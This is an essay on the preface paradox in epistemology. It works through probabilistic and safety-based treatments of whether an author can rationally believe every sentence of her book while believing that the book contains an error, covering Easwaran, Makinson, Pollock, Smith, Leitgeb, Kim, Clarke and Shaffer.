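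At a credence of 0.99, the expected score of a belief is 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.90. The author's 1,000 beliefs about the sentences in her book therefore have an expected score of 900, compared with 0 if she suspends judgement about all of them. This total does not depend on whether the claims are independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Independence affects only her credence in the preface claim. If that credence is 0.99996, believing the preface claim adds 0.9996 to her expected score.

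| What the author believes | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The 1,000 sentences | 900 |
| The sentences and the preface claim | just under 901 |
| The sentences and the whole-book claim | just over 891 |
| The sentences, the preface claim and the whole-book claim | 892 |

The author gets the highest expected score by believing the sentences and the preface claim. Believing the whole-book claim as well would lower her expected score by almost 9 points. If exactly ten sentences are false, she scores 990 − 90 + 1 = 901. If none are false, which has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance, she scores 1,000 − 9 = 991, compared with 1,000 if she had not believed the preface claim.

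This argument does not permit her to believe both p and not-p. Exactly one of those beliefs would be true, so their total score would be 1 − 9 = −8, whatever her credence in p. She would score 0 by suspending judgement about both, so believing both leaves her worse off in every possible situation.

With the same scores, any inconsistent set of fewer than ten beliefs has a negative total. At least one belief in an inconsistent set is false, so k such beliefs score at most (k − 1) − 9, or k − 10. Anna's book of two sentences, with its preface, would score at most 2 − 9 = −7, so she should not keep all three beliefs. The 1,001 beliefs of the longer book can score as much as 991. This explains why a preface that would be absurd in a two-sentence book is reasonable in a long one.

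Easwaran also has an argument that does not require the author to care about expected scores. He calls a set of beliefs *strongly coherent* if no alternative set would do at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. Suppose that every possible situation has a probability above zero, and that the author believes every claim whose probability is above the threshold and none whose probability is below it. Then no other set of beliefs has a higher expected score than hers. But a set that did at least as well in every situation and better in one would have a higher expected score. So her beliefs are strongly coherent even though they are inconsistent.

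The probabilities in this proof are only a tool for calculation. Easwaran thinks beliefs are more basic than credences, and that a probability function merely summarises the pattern of a person's beliefs. An author can therefore have strongly coherent beliefs without ever having assigned a probability to a claim.

The argument depends on the scores. If the penalty for a false belief were 999 points instead of 9, the threshold would be 0.999. The expected score of each sentence would be 0.99 − 9.99 = −9, and the author should suspend judgement about all of them. Easwaran follows William James in holding that people differ in how they weigh gaining truths against avoiding errors. Any finite penalty still permits inconsistent beliefs if her credences are high enough and the book is long enough. But someone who thinks that no number of true beliefs can make up for a known falsehood among them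 will object to adding up the scores at all. Easwaran acknowledges that adding them up is a substantial assumption, and that rationality may require more than strong coherence.

Nor can scores help with the knowledge version, since no number of true beliefs would let the author know a falsehood.

### What becomes of deductive argument

Critics reply that giving up closure and consistency would make deductive argument useless. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* observes, we criticise people both for inconsistency and for missing the obvious consequences of what they believe. Suppose a critic shows Anna that a conclusion follows from five premises she accepts. If rational beliefs need not be closed under conjunction, she could apparently keep believing each premise, agree that the argument is valid, and still refuse to believe the conclusion. If the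 critic instead showed that five of her claims lead to a contradiction, she could reply that she always expected some of her beliefs to be false, and keep believing all five.

Christensen answers that logic constrains credences instead of all-or-nothing beliefs. For example, "Socrates is mortal" follows from "All humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human". Anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability must therefore be at least as confident that Socrates is mortal as she is that both premises are true, so the argument can still change her mind.

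But her confidence in both premises together may be hard to judge, since people usually consider premises one at a time. A result that Makinson traces to George Boole and Ernest Adams solves this problem. A person's *uncertainty* about a claim is 1 minus her credence in it. If an argument is valid, the uncertainty of its conclusion is no greater than the sum of its premises' uncertainties. This is because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that cannot exceed the sum of the premises' separate chances of being false, whether or not the premises are independent.

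If Anna has a credence of 0.99 in each of her five premises, her uncertainty about the conclusion can be at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, so her credence in it must be at least 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9 she must believe it, so the critic's argument works. But if she has a credence of 0.99 in each of 1,000 premises, the upper bound on her uncertainty is 10, which places no limit on her credence in the conclusion because uncertainty can't exceed 1. The inference from all the sentences in a book to the whole-book claim is an argument of this kind. For the bound to guarantee a credence of 0.99 in that claim for a book of 1,000 sentences, her average uncertainty per sentence would have to be no more than 0.00001.

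The bound also shows when a contradiction requires someone to give up a belief. A contradiction has an uncertainty of 1, so if five claims lead to one, their uncertainties must add up to at least 1. Their average uncertainty is then at least 0.2, so Anna cannot have a credence above 0.8 in all five. If the threshold for belief is 0.9, she must stop believing at least one of them, even if she expects to be wrong about something. If 1,001 claims lead to a contradiction, their average uncertainty need only be about 0.001. The author's uncertainty about each of her sentences is already ten times that, so she does not have to give up any of them.

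*Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* (2017) notes that Foley also distinguishes a person's beliefs, which are not closed under conjunction, from her deductive reasoning, which is. In a proof by contradiction, for example, a mathematician works out what follows from a supposition she may not believe. She can conjoin her suppositions freely, whatever principles govern her beliefs.

### Conjunction as a lossy rule

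Makinson concluded from the bound that we can keep the rule of conjunction if we use it sparingly. He called the rule "lossy", by analogy with methods of compressing digital images that lose some detail each time. We accept that loss if the image is sharp to begin with and we do not compress it too often. Each use of conjunction can similarly add uncertainty, so it is best to start from premises well above the threshold and combine only a few. If two claims each have an uncertainty of 0.01, the uncertainty of their conjunction is 0.02 minus the chance that both are false, so it is at most 0.02.

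Some other tempting rules set no limit on how much probability can be lost in one step. Suppose someone knows only that Tweety is a bird and is almost certain that Tweety flies. If she learns that Tweety is also a penguin, her credence that Tweety flies can drop to nearly zero. Makinson shows that adding a premise in this way can reduce a conclusion's probability to zero in one step, however high it was. A single use of conjunction cannot do this if both claims have a probability above 0.5.

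He considered three other ways to save conjunction and thought that none of them succeeded. One is to reason with any claim that passes the threshold as if it were certain. This is quick, and people often do it, but it leads back to the lottery paradox. Another is to count a rule as sound if we can make its conclusion as probable as we like by making its premises probable enough. Conjunction passes this test, but the author cannot make her premises as probable as she likes, because she has to reason from the evidence she has. The third starts from the fact that adding a premise usually lowers a conclusion's probability only a little. This gives conjunction some support, because one can derive it from the rule that lets one add premises, together with weaker rules. But an added premise sometimes removes almost all of the conclusion's probability, as it does with Tweety.

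Makinson also answered the worry that, because any statement follows from inconsistent premises in classical logic, the author seems entitled to believe that the Moon is made of cheese. If the sentences of the book are compatible with one another, she can derive this only by using all 1,001 of her beliefs as premises. Their uncertainties add up to about 10, so the derivation gives her no reason to believe the conclusion.

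In his test, whether a known inconsistency is tolerable depends on the size of the smallest inconsistent subset of the beliefs. Suppose a historian gives two different dates for the same battle in a book of 3,000 sentences. The book's length doesn't excuse the mistake, because two sentences are enough to produce the contradiction and she can easily find and fix it.

### What the critics can still say

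These replies show that short arguments from well-supported premises keep their force, but arguments from weaker premises are less secure. Suppose that the threshold is 0.9, and a traveller has a credence of exactly 0.9 that her train leaves at nine and the same credence that the journey takes an hour. If the two are independent, her credence that both are true is 0.81. The threshold view therefore permits her to believe each claim but not their conjunction. This sounds wrong, and we cannot blame the number of premises when there are only two. A defender can reply that she is only just confident enough to believe each claim, and that we would normally expect her to say "probably". This is reasonable, but the defender then concedes that some rational beliefs are too weak to support even a two-premise argument.

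The bound also assumes that the reasoning contains no mistakes. For anyone who might have made one, a long deduction adds uncertainty beyond that of the premises. Talbott discusses Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which contained an error when Wiles first presented it. When Wiles produced a new proof a year later, he could not rationally be certain that it had no errors, so he should have been less confident in the theorem than in the conjunction of his premises.

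Talbott applies the same point to Christensen's alternative to consistency. Psychologists have found that even people trained in statistics often have credences that violate the laws of probability. Talbott imagines a psychologist, Amos, who accepts this evidence but insists that his own credences are perfectly coherent. Amos seems as overconfident as a historian who insists that his book has no errors, yet an ideally rational person in Christensen's sense would have perfectly coherent credences. Talbott concludes that Christensen has moved a logical ideal that is too demanding for people from beliefs to credences. The objection weakens the argument that beliefs need not be consistent because people who know their limits cannot expect to meet that requirement, but it does not show that beliefs must be consistent.

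A more serious difficulty concerns what beliefs are for. When Anna believes that the Wall collapsed in 1989, she can use this as a premise without asking how sure she is. If conjunction is lossy, she has to keep track of how uncertain each premise is and how many she has already combined. She then seems to be reasoning with her credences, and it is unclear what she gains by also having beliefs. Easwaran can reply that the beliefs are the real states and the probabilities only summarise them, but he admits that he still needs an account of how beliefs guide action without credences. Critics who think that believing something means being ready to rely on it in further reasoning can therefore accept all the calculations above and still deny that the author should believe every sentence in her book.

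## The view that rational beliefs must be consistent

Philosophers who think that believing a claim means being ready to reason from it tend to keep both consistency and closure under conjunction. On these principles the author's beliefs cannot all be rational, so these philosophers have to find a fault in the story. Some deny that she may believe the preface claim. Others deny that she commits herself to every sentence, or argue that her attitudes do not clash. Their answers are easiest to compare using the earlier book of 1,000 independent sentences, each with a 0.99 chance of being true. It has ten expected errors and a chance of about 0.00004 of containing none.

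### Pollock: the sentences defeat the preface claim

John Pollock thought the preface threatened the author's justification for believing anything in the book, which is worse than inconsistency. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Pollock (1986) gives the author a friend who is a probability theorist. The friend argues that such a long book almost certainly contains a falsehood, so the author cannot reasonably believe everything in it. No claim looks more doubtful than the rest, so he cannot reasonably give up only some of them. The friend concludes that he is not justified in believing any. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) showed that the same argument would leave every colour judgement unjustified. Suppose that colour vision is at most 99.9% reliable. Among 10,000 colour judgements at least one is then almost certainly wrong, so by the friend's argument none of them is justified,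 and every colour judgement belongs to some such set.

Pollock's answer relies on *defeasible* reasons, which justify a belief until further information defeats them. High probability provides such a reason. Most theorems in textbooks by eminent topologists are true, so a reader has reason to believe a theorem she finds in chapter 5 of one. If she then finds a counterexample, she has a *rebutting* defeater, which is a reason to think the theorem false. If she instead reads a review saying that a subtle mistake early in chapter 5 affects many later theorems, she has an *undercutting* defeater. The general reliability of such textbooks no longer supports the theorem, although she has not learned that it is false.

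In a lottery that one ticket must win, someone has equally good reason to believe of each ticket that it will lose, so she has no ground for believing this of some tickets and not others. Pollock therefore holds that she may not believe it of any ticket, which he calls *collective defeat*. The author's friend in effect treats sentences like tickets. Pollock replies that the truth of some sentences does not count against the truth of the rest, whereas each losing ticket makes the remaining tickets more likely to win.

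The general probability of an error in the book of 1,000 sentences is 0.99996. Given that 999 particular sentences are true, it drops to 0.01, the chance that the remaining sentence is false. The author's reasons for her sentences therefore undercut her reason for the preface claim. Pollock compares the friend's mistake with the gambler's fallacy. The chance of at least one tail in six tosses of a fair coin is 63/64, but after five heads it is 1/2.

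But the gambler has seen the five heads, while the author only has reasons for her 999 sentences, and the friend disputes those reasons. Pollock addressed this gap with the principle that undercutting defeaters take precedence over rebutting ones. His example is a room that sometimes fills with green poison gas. A lamp inside shines green when the air is clear and white when there is gas, but seen through the gas from the window, even a white lamp looks green. So the designers put a television camera right in front of the lamp. If the lamp looks green through the window and white on the screen, we should believe the screen, because a white lamp means there is gas, and gas makes the view through the window unreliable.

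This comparison does not support Pollock's answer well enough. The gas explains why the window misleads, but nothing about the author's sentences explains why the general statistics would mislead in her case. The claim that undercuts the statistics, that 999 particular sentences are all true, also has a probability of only about 0.00004. Pollock can rely on it because he holds that an argument is as good as its weakest link, so a conjunction has as much support as its worst-supported part. Anyone who agrees with Makinson that a conjunction can have less support than any of its parts will reject Pollock's answer.

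By 1994 Pollock had adopted a different diagnosis that does not need the precedence principle. He considered every way of labelling the steps in a body of reasoning as defeated or undefeated. A step is undefeated if everything it rests on is undefeated and everything that would defeat it is defeated. A lottery has as many consistent labellings as it has tickets, and each one defeats the conclusion that a different ticket will lose, so the holder may not believe of any ticket that it will lose.

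The book has only one consistent labelling, in which we keep every sentence and reject the preface claim. If we reject one sentence, the other 999 still undercut the argument for the preface claim, so nothing defeats the rejected sentence. If we reject two, the argument against each relies on the truth of all the others, including the other rejected one, so again nothing defeats either. OSCAR, Pollock's automated reasoning program, found the same single labelling for a version with three sentences.

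The author may therefore believe that everything in the book is true, even though the probability of this is 0.00004. Pollock replies that "books of this general sort usually contain falsehoods" is about a kind of book, and that we can apply it to a particular book only defeasibly. Because the author is justified in believing every sentence in this book, Pollock puts the probability that it contains a falsehood at zero.

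Pollock's own argument about lotteries makes it hard to accept that an author is justified in believing that her whole book is free of errors. He holds that nobody is justified in believing that a given ticket will lose, because someone who believed it should refuse to pay a dollar for a one-in-a-million chance of a billion dollars, and refusing would be foolish. Now suppose that someone offers the author, for a dollar, a ticket that pays a billion dollars if her book contains an error. If she is justified in believing that it contains none, she should refuse that ticket too.

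### Smith: what would need explaining

Martin Smith reaches the same verdict from a different theory of evidence. In *Between Probability and Certainty*, he rejects the assumption, made by many philosophers, that the more probable a claim is on someone's evidence, the more justified she is in believing it. He uses a case adapted from L. J. Cohen. A hundred people attended a concert, only one of them bought a ticket, and Joe was there. It is 99% likely that Joe gatecrashed, yet few people would accuse him on the statistics alone. Most would accept the word of a witness who saw him climb the fence, although a witness may well be wrong more than 1% of the time. If the witness is wrong about Joe, something out of the ordinary happened, such as her lying or making a mistake, whereas Joe could be the one person who paid without anything out of the ordinary happening.

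Smith (2020), in *The Hardest Paradox for Closure*, says that evidence *normically supports* a claim if, given that evidence, the claim's falsehood would be abnormal, that is, would need a special explanation. "Abnormal" here does not mean rare. A driver who says "that's not normal" when the car won't start partly means that something must be causing it. Smith holds that a person is justified in believing exactly what her evidence normically supports.

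Suppose that the author has good evidence of the usual kind for each of her 1,000 sentences. If one of them is false, there must be an explanation, such as a misdated letter or a slip in her notes. The whole-book claim is false only if at least one sentence is false, so its falsity would also need an explanation. Closure therefore holds, and she is justified in believing the whole-book claim. A book with no errors would need no such explanation, because her research would simply have given the right result every time. So her fallibility and the errors in similar books justify her in believing that an error is very likely, but not that there is one. Smith gives this answer to the preface in chapter 4 of his book, where he defends closure for inferences from many premises.

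Smith also has a positive argument for closure. If someone filling in a truth table wrote "T" under each of 1,000 claims and then hesitated over the column for their conjunction, we would think that she did not know how to complete the table. Smith doubts that believing each of several claims differs psychologically from believing their conjunction. If he is right, nobody could follow an instruction to believe all the sentences but not the whole-book claim.

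Smith calls it "a serious cost" that the author is justified in believing her book free of falsehoods, but thinks it unclear whether giving up closure would be any better. He had already allowed in his own book that evidence may sometimes justify a belief that is very unlikely to be true on that evidence. Calling the belief "unlikely" understates the problem. The expected number of errors in a book of this length is ten, so by Smith's standard the author should expect about ten abnormal events while remaining justified in believing that none has occurred.

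### An author whose last twenty books all contained errors

Suppose the author has published twenty such books, she checked each as carefully as the new one, and readers found about ten errors in every one. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 21/22, or about 0.95, that the new book contains an error, before she considers any of its sentences.

This record gives her a better reason for the preface claim, but it does not change Pollock's verdict, because given that 999 of the new sentences are true, the chance that the last is false is still about 0.01. If she had followed Pollock's advice each time she published, she would have believed that every sentence in the book was true, and she would have been wrong all twenty times. She would now believe the same of the twenty-first book. Pollock could answer that a bad enough record weakens her reasons for the individual sentences.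 That would be right if half of them had been wrong, but 990 in every 1,000 were true.

On Smith's theory, whether she is justified in believing the preface claim depends on why her earlier books contained errors. If the errors were slips with unrelated causes, she is still not justified, because a book without errors needs no explanation, whereas a white raven would need one after we had seen many black ones. But if her earlier books all took population figures from the same faulty almanac, and the new one does too, an error-free book would need an explanation. She is then justified in believing the preface claim and must give up her belief in some of the book's sentences.

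In the case of scattered slips, she too would have believed twenty false whole-book claims. A defender of Smith can reply that justified beliefs are sometimes false, and that she may still bet on an error because she is nearly certain that there is one. But one reason for requiring consistency was that we should be able to rely on our beliefs in further reasoning and action, and she would be foolish to rely on her belief in a whole-book claim. This record of false beliefs therefore counts heavily against keeping closure by giving up the preface claim. It does not affect Smith's narrower point that a high probability of error does not by itself justify an outright belief.

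### When a referee reports an error

Nobody can reject the preface claim if an infallible witness confirms it. Smith discusses a case by Francesco Praolini in which the author submits her book to the Perfectly Omniscient Press, whose referee reports that exactly one claim in it is false. Smith answers that the report removes her justification only for the claims that were least justified before it. He imagines a guest at a reception who tells an eminent primatologist three things about primates, one from an encyclopedia, one from a newspaper and one from a conversation. She says that something he said was wrong, but someone leads her away before she can explain. Smith thinks the guest may keep the first two beliefs and drop the one he picked up in conversation.

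This is sensible for three claims, but it has odd results for 1,000. Suppose four of the author's sentences each have a 0.05 chance of being false, the other 996 each have the usual 0.01, and Smith's ranking by justification puts the same four at the bottom. After the report, the author gives up the four and keeps the 996. By closure, she is then justified in believing that the false sentence is one of the four, although the probability of this is about 0.02.

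If all 1,000 sentences were equally justified, the author would lose her justification for all of them. Smith accepts this and compares it with learning that one box in a row of cereal boxes is empty. Praolini objects that the report is good news, since the author should have expected many more errors. In our book, the report raises the probability of each sentence from 0.99 to 0.999. Smith replies that a defender of closure already rejects this reasoning, because she holds that the author was justified in believing there were no errors. His reply is consistent, but it will satisfy only readers who already share that view.

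### Leitgeb: a commitment to most of the sentences

Hannes Leitgeb proposed in 2014 that an author who publishes a great many statements asserts only that the vast majority of them are true, not that all of them are. The belief she expresses is the same. It is compatible with the preface claim, so she can believe both, and their conjunction too.

Suppose "the vast majority" of 1,000 sentences means at least 980. With ten expected errors, the probability that at least 980 are true is a little over 0.998. If the phrase means at least 990, the probability is only about 0.58, so the proposal works only if the phrase leaves enough room for error. The author whose last twenty books contained errors causes no difficulty for the proposal, because with about ten errors in each book, what she asserted in each was still true.

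The main drawback is that the author no longer commits herself to any particular sentence. A reader who looks up the date of a battle learns only that most sentences in the book are true, and has to infer that this one probably is. The author also cannot use five of her sentences as premises in chapter nine, because all five could be false while 980 others were true. Leitgeb replies that belief depends on context in a way that leaves ordinary single assertions unchanged. When someone makes one statement, the vast majority of her statements can only be that statement. If "the vast majority" means at least 98%, she commits herself to every sentence in a group of up to 49, and one may be false only if the group has 50 or more.

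This protects short arguments, as Makinson's sparing use of conjunction does. But the author is then committed to a sentence when she says it in a lecture and not when she prints it among 999 others, although her evidence is the same. Cevolani (2017), in *Fallibilism, verisimilitude, and the Preface Paradox*, argues instead that she accepts the whole book, in a fallible sense of belief that lets a person accept a claim that is probably false if it is close to the truth, as a book is when 990 of its 1,000 sentences are true. Accepting the whole book keeps every date and name in it, which a statement about how many sentences are true leaves out. But the author then accepts something she thinks is very probably false, so accepting a claim can no longer mean taking it to be true.

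### Jacquette: separate evidence for separate claims

Dale Jacquette thought that the paradox arose from leaving out the evidence for each claim. His *Logic of the Preface Paradox* (2008) describes an author who believes both that her book is probably free of errors and that it probably contains some. Jacquette indexes each probability to the evidence behind it. An error is improbable given her writing, checking and proofreading, but probable given human fallibility and her experience with other books. The two statements are consistent, just as the next prime minister can be likely to be a conservative given that the parties usually alternate, and unlikely to be one given the exit polls.

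In our example of 1,000 sentences, the author could not make even the first of Jacquette's statements, because the book almost certainly contains an error given her checking alone.

The more general difficulty is that a rational person uses all her evidence together. Jacquette admits that if a single probability takes account of everything the author knows, the paradox "obviously returns". He replies that the two bodies of evidence will almost never be exactly equal in strength, so the author should believe whichever claim has better support, which he expects to be the preface claim. This is reasonable advice for choosing between the whole-book claim and the preface claim. But the author also believes each sentence in the book, and those beliefs together already conflict with the preface claim. The index no longer helps her with that conflict once she has pooled her evidence.

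### Kim: what "surely" means in a preface

Brian Kim argues in *This paper surely contains some errors* that philosophers misread prefaces. He says they assume that an author's preface asserts that her book contains errors, and that she may rationally believe what she reasonably asserts. Kim notes that authors usually write that there are "surely", "undoubtedly" or "bound to be" errors, and he argues that these words change what they assert.

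In Kim's example, Sue praises the success of quantum mechanics and Bill, a fellow student, replies that surely the theory is false. It would be odd for Bill to say flatly that it is false, because he has no evidence that it is. Kim suggests that by saying "surely", Bill appeals to evidence that he does not have and cannot specify, but hopes Sue will agree exists. An author who writes that her book surely contains errors does the same. Her remark is reasonable even though, in Kim's view, she may not rationally believe the preface claim. She may believe all 1,000 sentences and the whole-book claim, so Kim reaches the same conclusion as Pollock and Smith, but by a different route.

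Kim thinks that an author can still use the remark to tell readers they may know better and to invite them to criticise the book. He contrasts this with the preface to the *Tractatus*, where Wittgenstein called the truth of his thoughts unassailable.

Kim says that authors never state flatly that their books contain errors, but Wilder and Passmore both did. Makinson's original argument also did not depend on the wording of prefaces, since his author relies on her record of past corrections. Kim answers that if such a record were strong evidence, a flat assertion of error would not sound so odd. But the assertion may sound odd because it suggests that the author knows where the errors are. Kim replies that if she adds that she does not know, she only admits that she lacks the evidence, as Bill would if he said that there were phenomena the theory could not explain but that he did not know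 which.

The author of twenty flawed books is in a much better position than Bill to believe that her next book contains an error. She has twenty lists of errata as evidence, and she doesn't need to know where the next error is, just as someone can know that a lottery has a winner without knowing who it is. Kim replies that if a record of errors counts as statistical evidence, the preface may become a version of the lottery, and the author would then not be rational in believing each of her sentences. For the most experienced authors, then, Kim defends consistency by rejecting belief in each sentence rather than belief in the preface claim.

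### Clarke: a change of context

In *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, Roger Clarke also denies that the author's beliefs conflict, but he explains this with a theory of belief. He holds that whether someone believes a claim depends partly on which alternatives she is taking seriously at the time. In his example, a historian, Jennifer, has just finished a series of lectures on her book. Professor Socrates accuses her of arrogance because she has made many claims and retracted none, and so must think she has made no errors. She replies that she has said nothing about that, and that she must be wrong somewhere. Clarke thinks the accusation sounds absurd and the reply reasonable, and he takes this as evidence that her beliefs are consistent.

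While Jennifer writes her 1,000 sentences, she rules out other ways the history could have gone but does not consider her own fallibility. In the preface she does consider it, and believes that the book contains an error. Clarke argues that consistency matters mainly because it gives deductive arguments their force. Since we consider an argument's premises and conclusion together, he requires consistency within each context but not between contexts.

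As a result, Jennifer does not believe any of the 1,000 sentences outright while she is writing the preface, only that each is very likely. She believes them outright again when she returns to the history. A critic may ask what she should believe if she considers all her evidence at once. Clarke replies that no human can do that for a whole book, and that anyone who could do it should not believe the sentences outright, because evidence of her own fallibility undermines them.

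He illustrates this with two claims. One expert tells Jennifer that team A will not win a game, another tells her that team B will not, and she knows that draws are possible but very rare. She should not believe both experts and also believe that one of them is wrong. The example is convincing, but defenders of inconsistent belief agree that beliefs about a short list of claims should be consistent. If Jennifer had researched 1,000 sentences, following Clarke's advice would mean suspending outright belief in all of them whenever she thought seriously about her record, even though 99% of them are likely to be true. Hong's account of knowledge also relies heavily on context, because it makes what someone counts as knowing relative to a question.

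## Shaffer's argument that the author cannot safely believe the whole book

Theories of rational belief do not settle the knowledge version of the paradox, since nobody can know both that every claim in the book is true and that at least one is false. Shaffer holds that the author knows that at least one claim is false but does not know that they are all true, because her belief that they are all true is unsafe.

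### The argument step by step

Shaffer's version of the puzzle has four claims about the author, which he labels PP1 to PP4.

- PP1: She knows every sentence in her book.
- PP2: She knows s₁, she knows s₂, and so on up to sₙ.
- PP3: She knows the whole-book claim, s₁ & s₂ & … & sₙ.
- PP4: She knows the preface claim, that at least one of s₁, …, sₙ is false.

PP2 only spells out PP1, PP3 follows from PP2 by closure under conjunction, and PP3 and PP4 contradict each other.

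Shaffer then applies the contrapositive of safety to the claim that the whole book is true. On this principle, someone does not know a claim if they believe it falsely in a close world.

1. The author believes the whole-book claim because she has carefully tried to verify each sentence.
2. People make mistakes in large and difficult tasks even when they are careful, and verifying a long book is a task of this kind.
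3. There are therefore close worlds in which she is just as careful and believes the whole-book claim on the same basis, but some sentence is false.
4. By safety, she does not know the whole-book claim in the actual world, so PP3 is false.

He draws the same conclusion about every book that is long enough, without saying how long that is.

Shaffer presents this as a "straight solution". He follows the philosopher Doris Olin in taking a paradox to be a set of claims that each seem reasonable but together appear to imply a contradiction. A straight solution shows that one of the claims is false. Shaffer's solution requires nothing as radical as dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. It relies on safety, which philosophers already used to explain cases like the stopped clock. It doesn't blame the author, who may have done everything a careful writer can do. In a footnote, Shaffer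 suggests that the solution might extend to rational belief.

Shaffer (2018), in *Safety, the Preface Paradox and Possible Worlds Semantics*, uses the same reasoning against the theory that a sentence's meaning is the set of all possible worlds in which it is true. A possible world is complete, so its description would be like an enormously long book. Shaffer argues that to know what a sentence means, a speaker would have to know vast conjunctions about such worlds, which nobody can believe safely. Since people do know what their sentences mean, he rejects the theory. He considers the reply that speakers need to grasp only smaller, incomplete worlds, but answers that these would still have to be very large.

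His test doesn't quite fit this case. The mistakes he has in mind are mostly about whether a description is consistent, which is a matter of logic. A consistent description is consistent in every possible world, so a correct belief that it is consistent passes his test automatically. He would need a broader test that also counted mistakes about similar descriptions.

### If she knows of a mistake, there is one

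Two objections to Shaffer's solution to the preface paradox rely only on principles that he accepts. Neither seems to have appeared in a published reply to him, although Hong's point about swapping the verbs in a preface is close to one of them.

According to that objection, Shaffer doesn't need safety. He holds that the author knows the preface claim. If she does, her book contains a false sentence, because knowledge is factive. PP1 and PP3 are then both false, and we can see this by considering only the actual world.

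Shaffer describes the close worlds as ones in which a sentence is false "as per PP4". But PP4 is about the book the author actually wrote. If she knows that the book contains an error, her belief in the whole book is already false in the actual world.

Safety can do something that factivity cannot only if the book contains no errors, as the table shows.

| | The book contains an error | The book contains no error |
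|---|---|---|
| Does she know the whole-book claim? | No, because it is false | It is true, but safety may show that she does not know it |
| Does she know the preface claim? | It is true, so she may know it | No, because it is false |

Shaffer accepts PP4, which commits him to the left-hand column, where factivity is enough. If he moved to the right-hand column, safety would have something to explain, but he would have to give up PP4. In his paper on meaning, Shaffer includes safety among the claims that produce the paradox and says that at least one of them must be rejected. But rejecting safety would not resolve the paradox, because PP3 and PP4 contradict each other even without it.

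Shaffer could improve the argument by weakening PP4 to the claim that the author knows an error is very likely. Her book might then be free of errors, and the safety condition would explain why she still does not know that it is. This result would be more interesting, but it would answer a different question, because the weaker claim does not contradict PP3. The remaining puzzle would be how an author could know that her book has no errors while also knowing that it almost certainly has some.

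Shaffer applies the safety test only to the claim that the whole book is true, but the preface claim that it contains an error may fail the test too. Suppose the book contains exactly one error, a wrong date that the author nearly corrected in proof. In a close world she did correct it but still believed that the book contained an error, because she based that belief on errors in her earlier books. Her belief is false in that world, so in the actual world it is true but unsafe, and by Shaffer's condition she does not know the preface claim. If the book contained ten unrelated errors, a world without any would presumably be further away, because ten separate things would have to go differently. Safety may therefore allow only some authors whose books contain errors to know the preface claim.

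Hong avoids this difficulty by stipulating that one claim in his author's book is false and asking how many of the others she knows.

### An unsafe book contains an unsafe sentence

Weakening PP4 does not help with the other objection, which concerns how the author's knowledge of the sentences relates to her knowledge of the whole book. Since PP3 follows from PP2 by closure under conjunction, anyone who rejects PP3 must reject either PP2 or closure. Shaffer does not say which he rejects.

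Shaffer gives mixed hints about whether the author knows each sentence in her book. He names only PP3 and PP4 as the claims that conflict, and says that the author fails to know the conjunction despite her efforts to verify each sentence. This suggests that she knows each sentence and that closure fails. But in his paper on meaning, he treats knowing a conjunction as equivalent to knowing each of its parts. If that is right, and the author does not know the conjunction, there is at least one sentence she does not know.

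Rejecting closure would make Shaffer's solution less modest than he presents it as. Hong repeats Saul Kripke's joke that someone who rejects closure would have to say after a flawless proof, "Oh no, I've just committed the fallacy of logical deduction!" The joke is a little unfair to those who reject closure only for long conjunctions. But Shaffer has a more serious problem, which can be shown in five steps: his use of safety gives no support for rejecting closure at all.

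1. Suppose that the author's belief in the whole-book claim is unsafe. Then there is a close world, v, in which she believes the whole-book claim and it is false.
2. A conjunction is false only if at least one of its parts is false. So some sentence in the book, say s₄₁₂, is false in v.
3. In v she believes every sentence in the book, including s₄₁₂.
4. So in v she believes s₄₁₂ and it is false.
5. Since v is close to the actual world, her belief in s₄₁₂ is unsafe in the actual world, and she does not know s₄₁₂.

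If safety makes PP3 false in this way, it also makes PP2 false. Closure is unaffected, because the author does not know all the premises. The same steps in reverse give Williamson's argument that the conjunction of safe beliefs is also safe.

Shaffer could resist this argument only by denying step 3, but his own description of the close worlds supports that step. In those worlds, the author believes the whole-book claim because she has tried to verify each sentence. It would be strange for her to believe the claim on that basis without believing every sentence.

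How much knowledge she loses depends on where the errors could have been. Suppose first that her belief in only one sentence is unsafe. A historian writes that a village had two bakeries at the end of 1912, relying on a trade directory printed that spring. One of the bakeries nearly closed in the autumn, but its owner found a loan. The sentence is true, but it could easily have been false, and she would still have believed it because the directory would have listed both bakeries. Suppose also that there is no close world in which she falsely believes any of her other 999 sentences.

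Her belief in the whole-book claim is then unsafe, as Shaffer says, but only because of the sentence about the bakeries. She does not know that sentence to be true, but safety gives no reason to deny that she knows each of the other 999, or that she could come to know their conjunction by inference. The book's length is irrelevant, since her belief in the whole of a two-sentence pamphlet would be just as unsafe if it included the sentence about the bakeries.

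Now suppose that each sentence rests on its own directory entry, and that each entry could easily have gone out of date without the author noticing. The table lists worlds close to the actual one for a book of three sentences. In every world listed, she believes all three sentences and the whole-book claim.

| World | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | Whole-book claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | true | true | true | true |
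| v₁ | false | true | true | false |
| v₂ | true | false | true | false |
| v₃ | true | true | false | false |

If a claim is false in any of these worlds, the author does not know it. Every claim in the table is false in at least one of them, so she knows none of the three sentences, although all of them are true. For a book of 1,000 sentences, there would be 1,000 such worlds. In each, 999 of her sentences would be true, but she would still know none of the 1,000.

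Shaffer's reasoning fits this second case better. He argues that error is a close possibility because people are fallible in complex tasks, and this applies equally to every sentence. If this is enough to make some sentence false in a close world, it gives no reason to think that the false sentence must be s₄₁₂ and not s₇. Taken at face value, his argument then threatens the author's knowledge of everything in her book. He clearly does not want this result, since he offers the solution as a way of avoiding radical conclusions.

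He could say that a typical book falls between the two cases. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 sentences are as weak as the one about the bakeries and the other 970 are safe. The author then knows 970 sentences but cannot tell which ones. This plausibly describes a careful author, and it removes the contradiction in the knowledge version. But it does so by rejecting PP1, the claim that she knows every sentence, which leaves PP3 without support. It also does not rely on Shaffer's general point about complex tasks, because the weakness lies in 30 particular sentences.

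### Mistakes that change the sentence

In the directory cases, the historian believes the same sentence in the close world as in the actual one, but the facts are different. More often, the facts stay the same and the author writes something else. Anna, for example, could easily have misread her notes and written that the Berlin Wall collapsed in 1988 instead of 1989. In that world she does not falsely believe her actual sentence, because she does not believe it at all.

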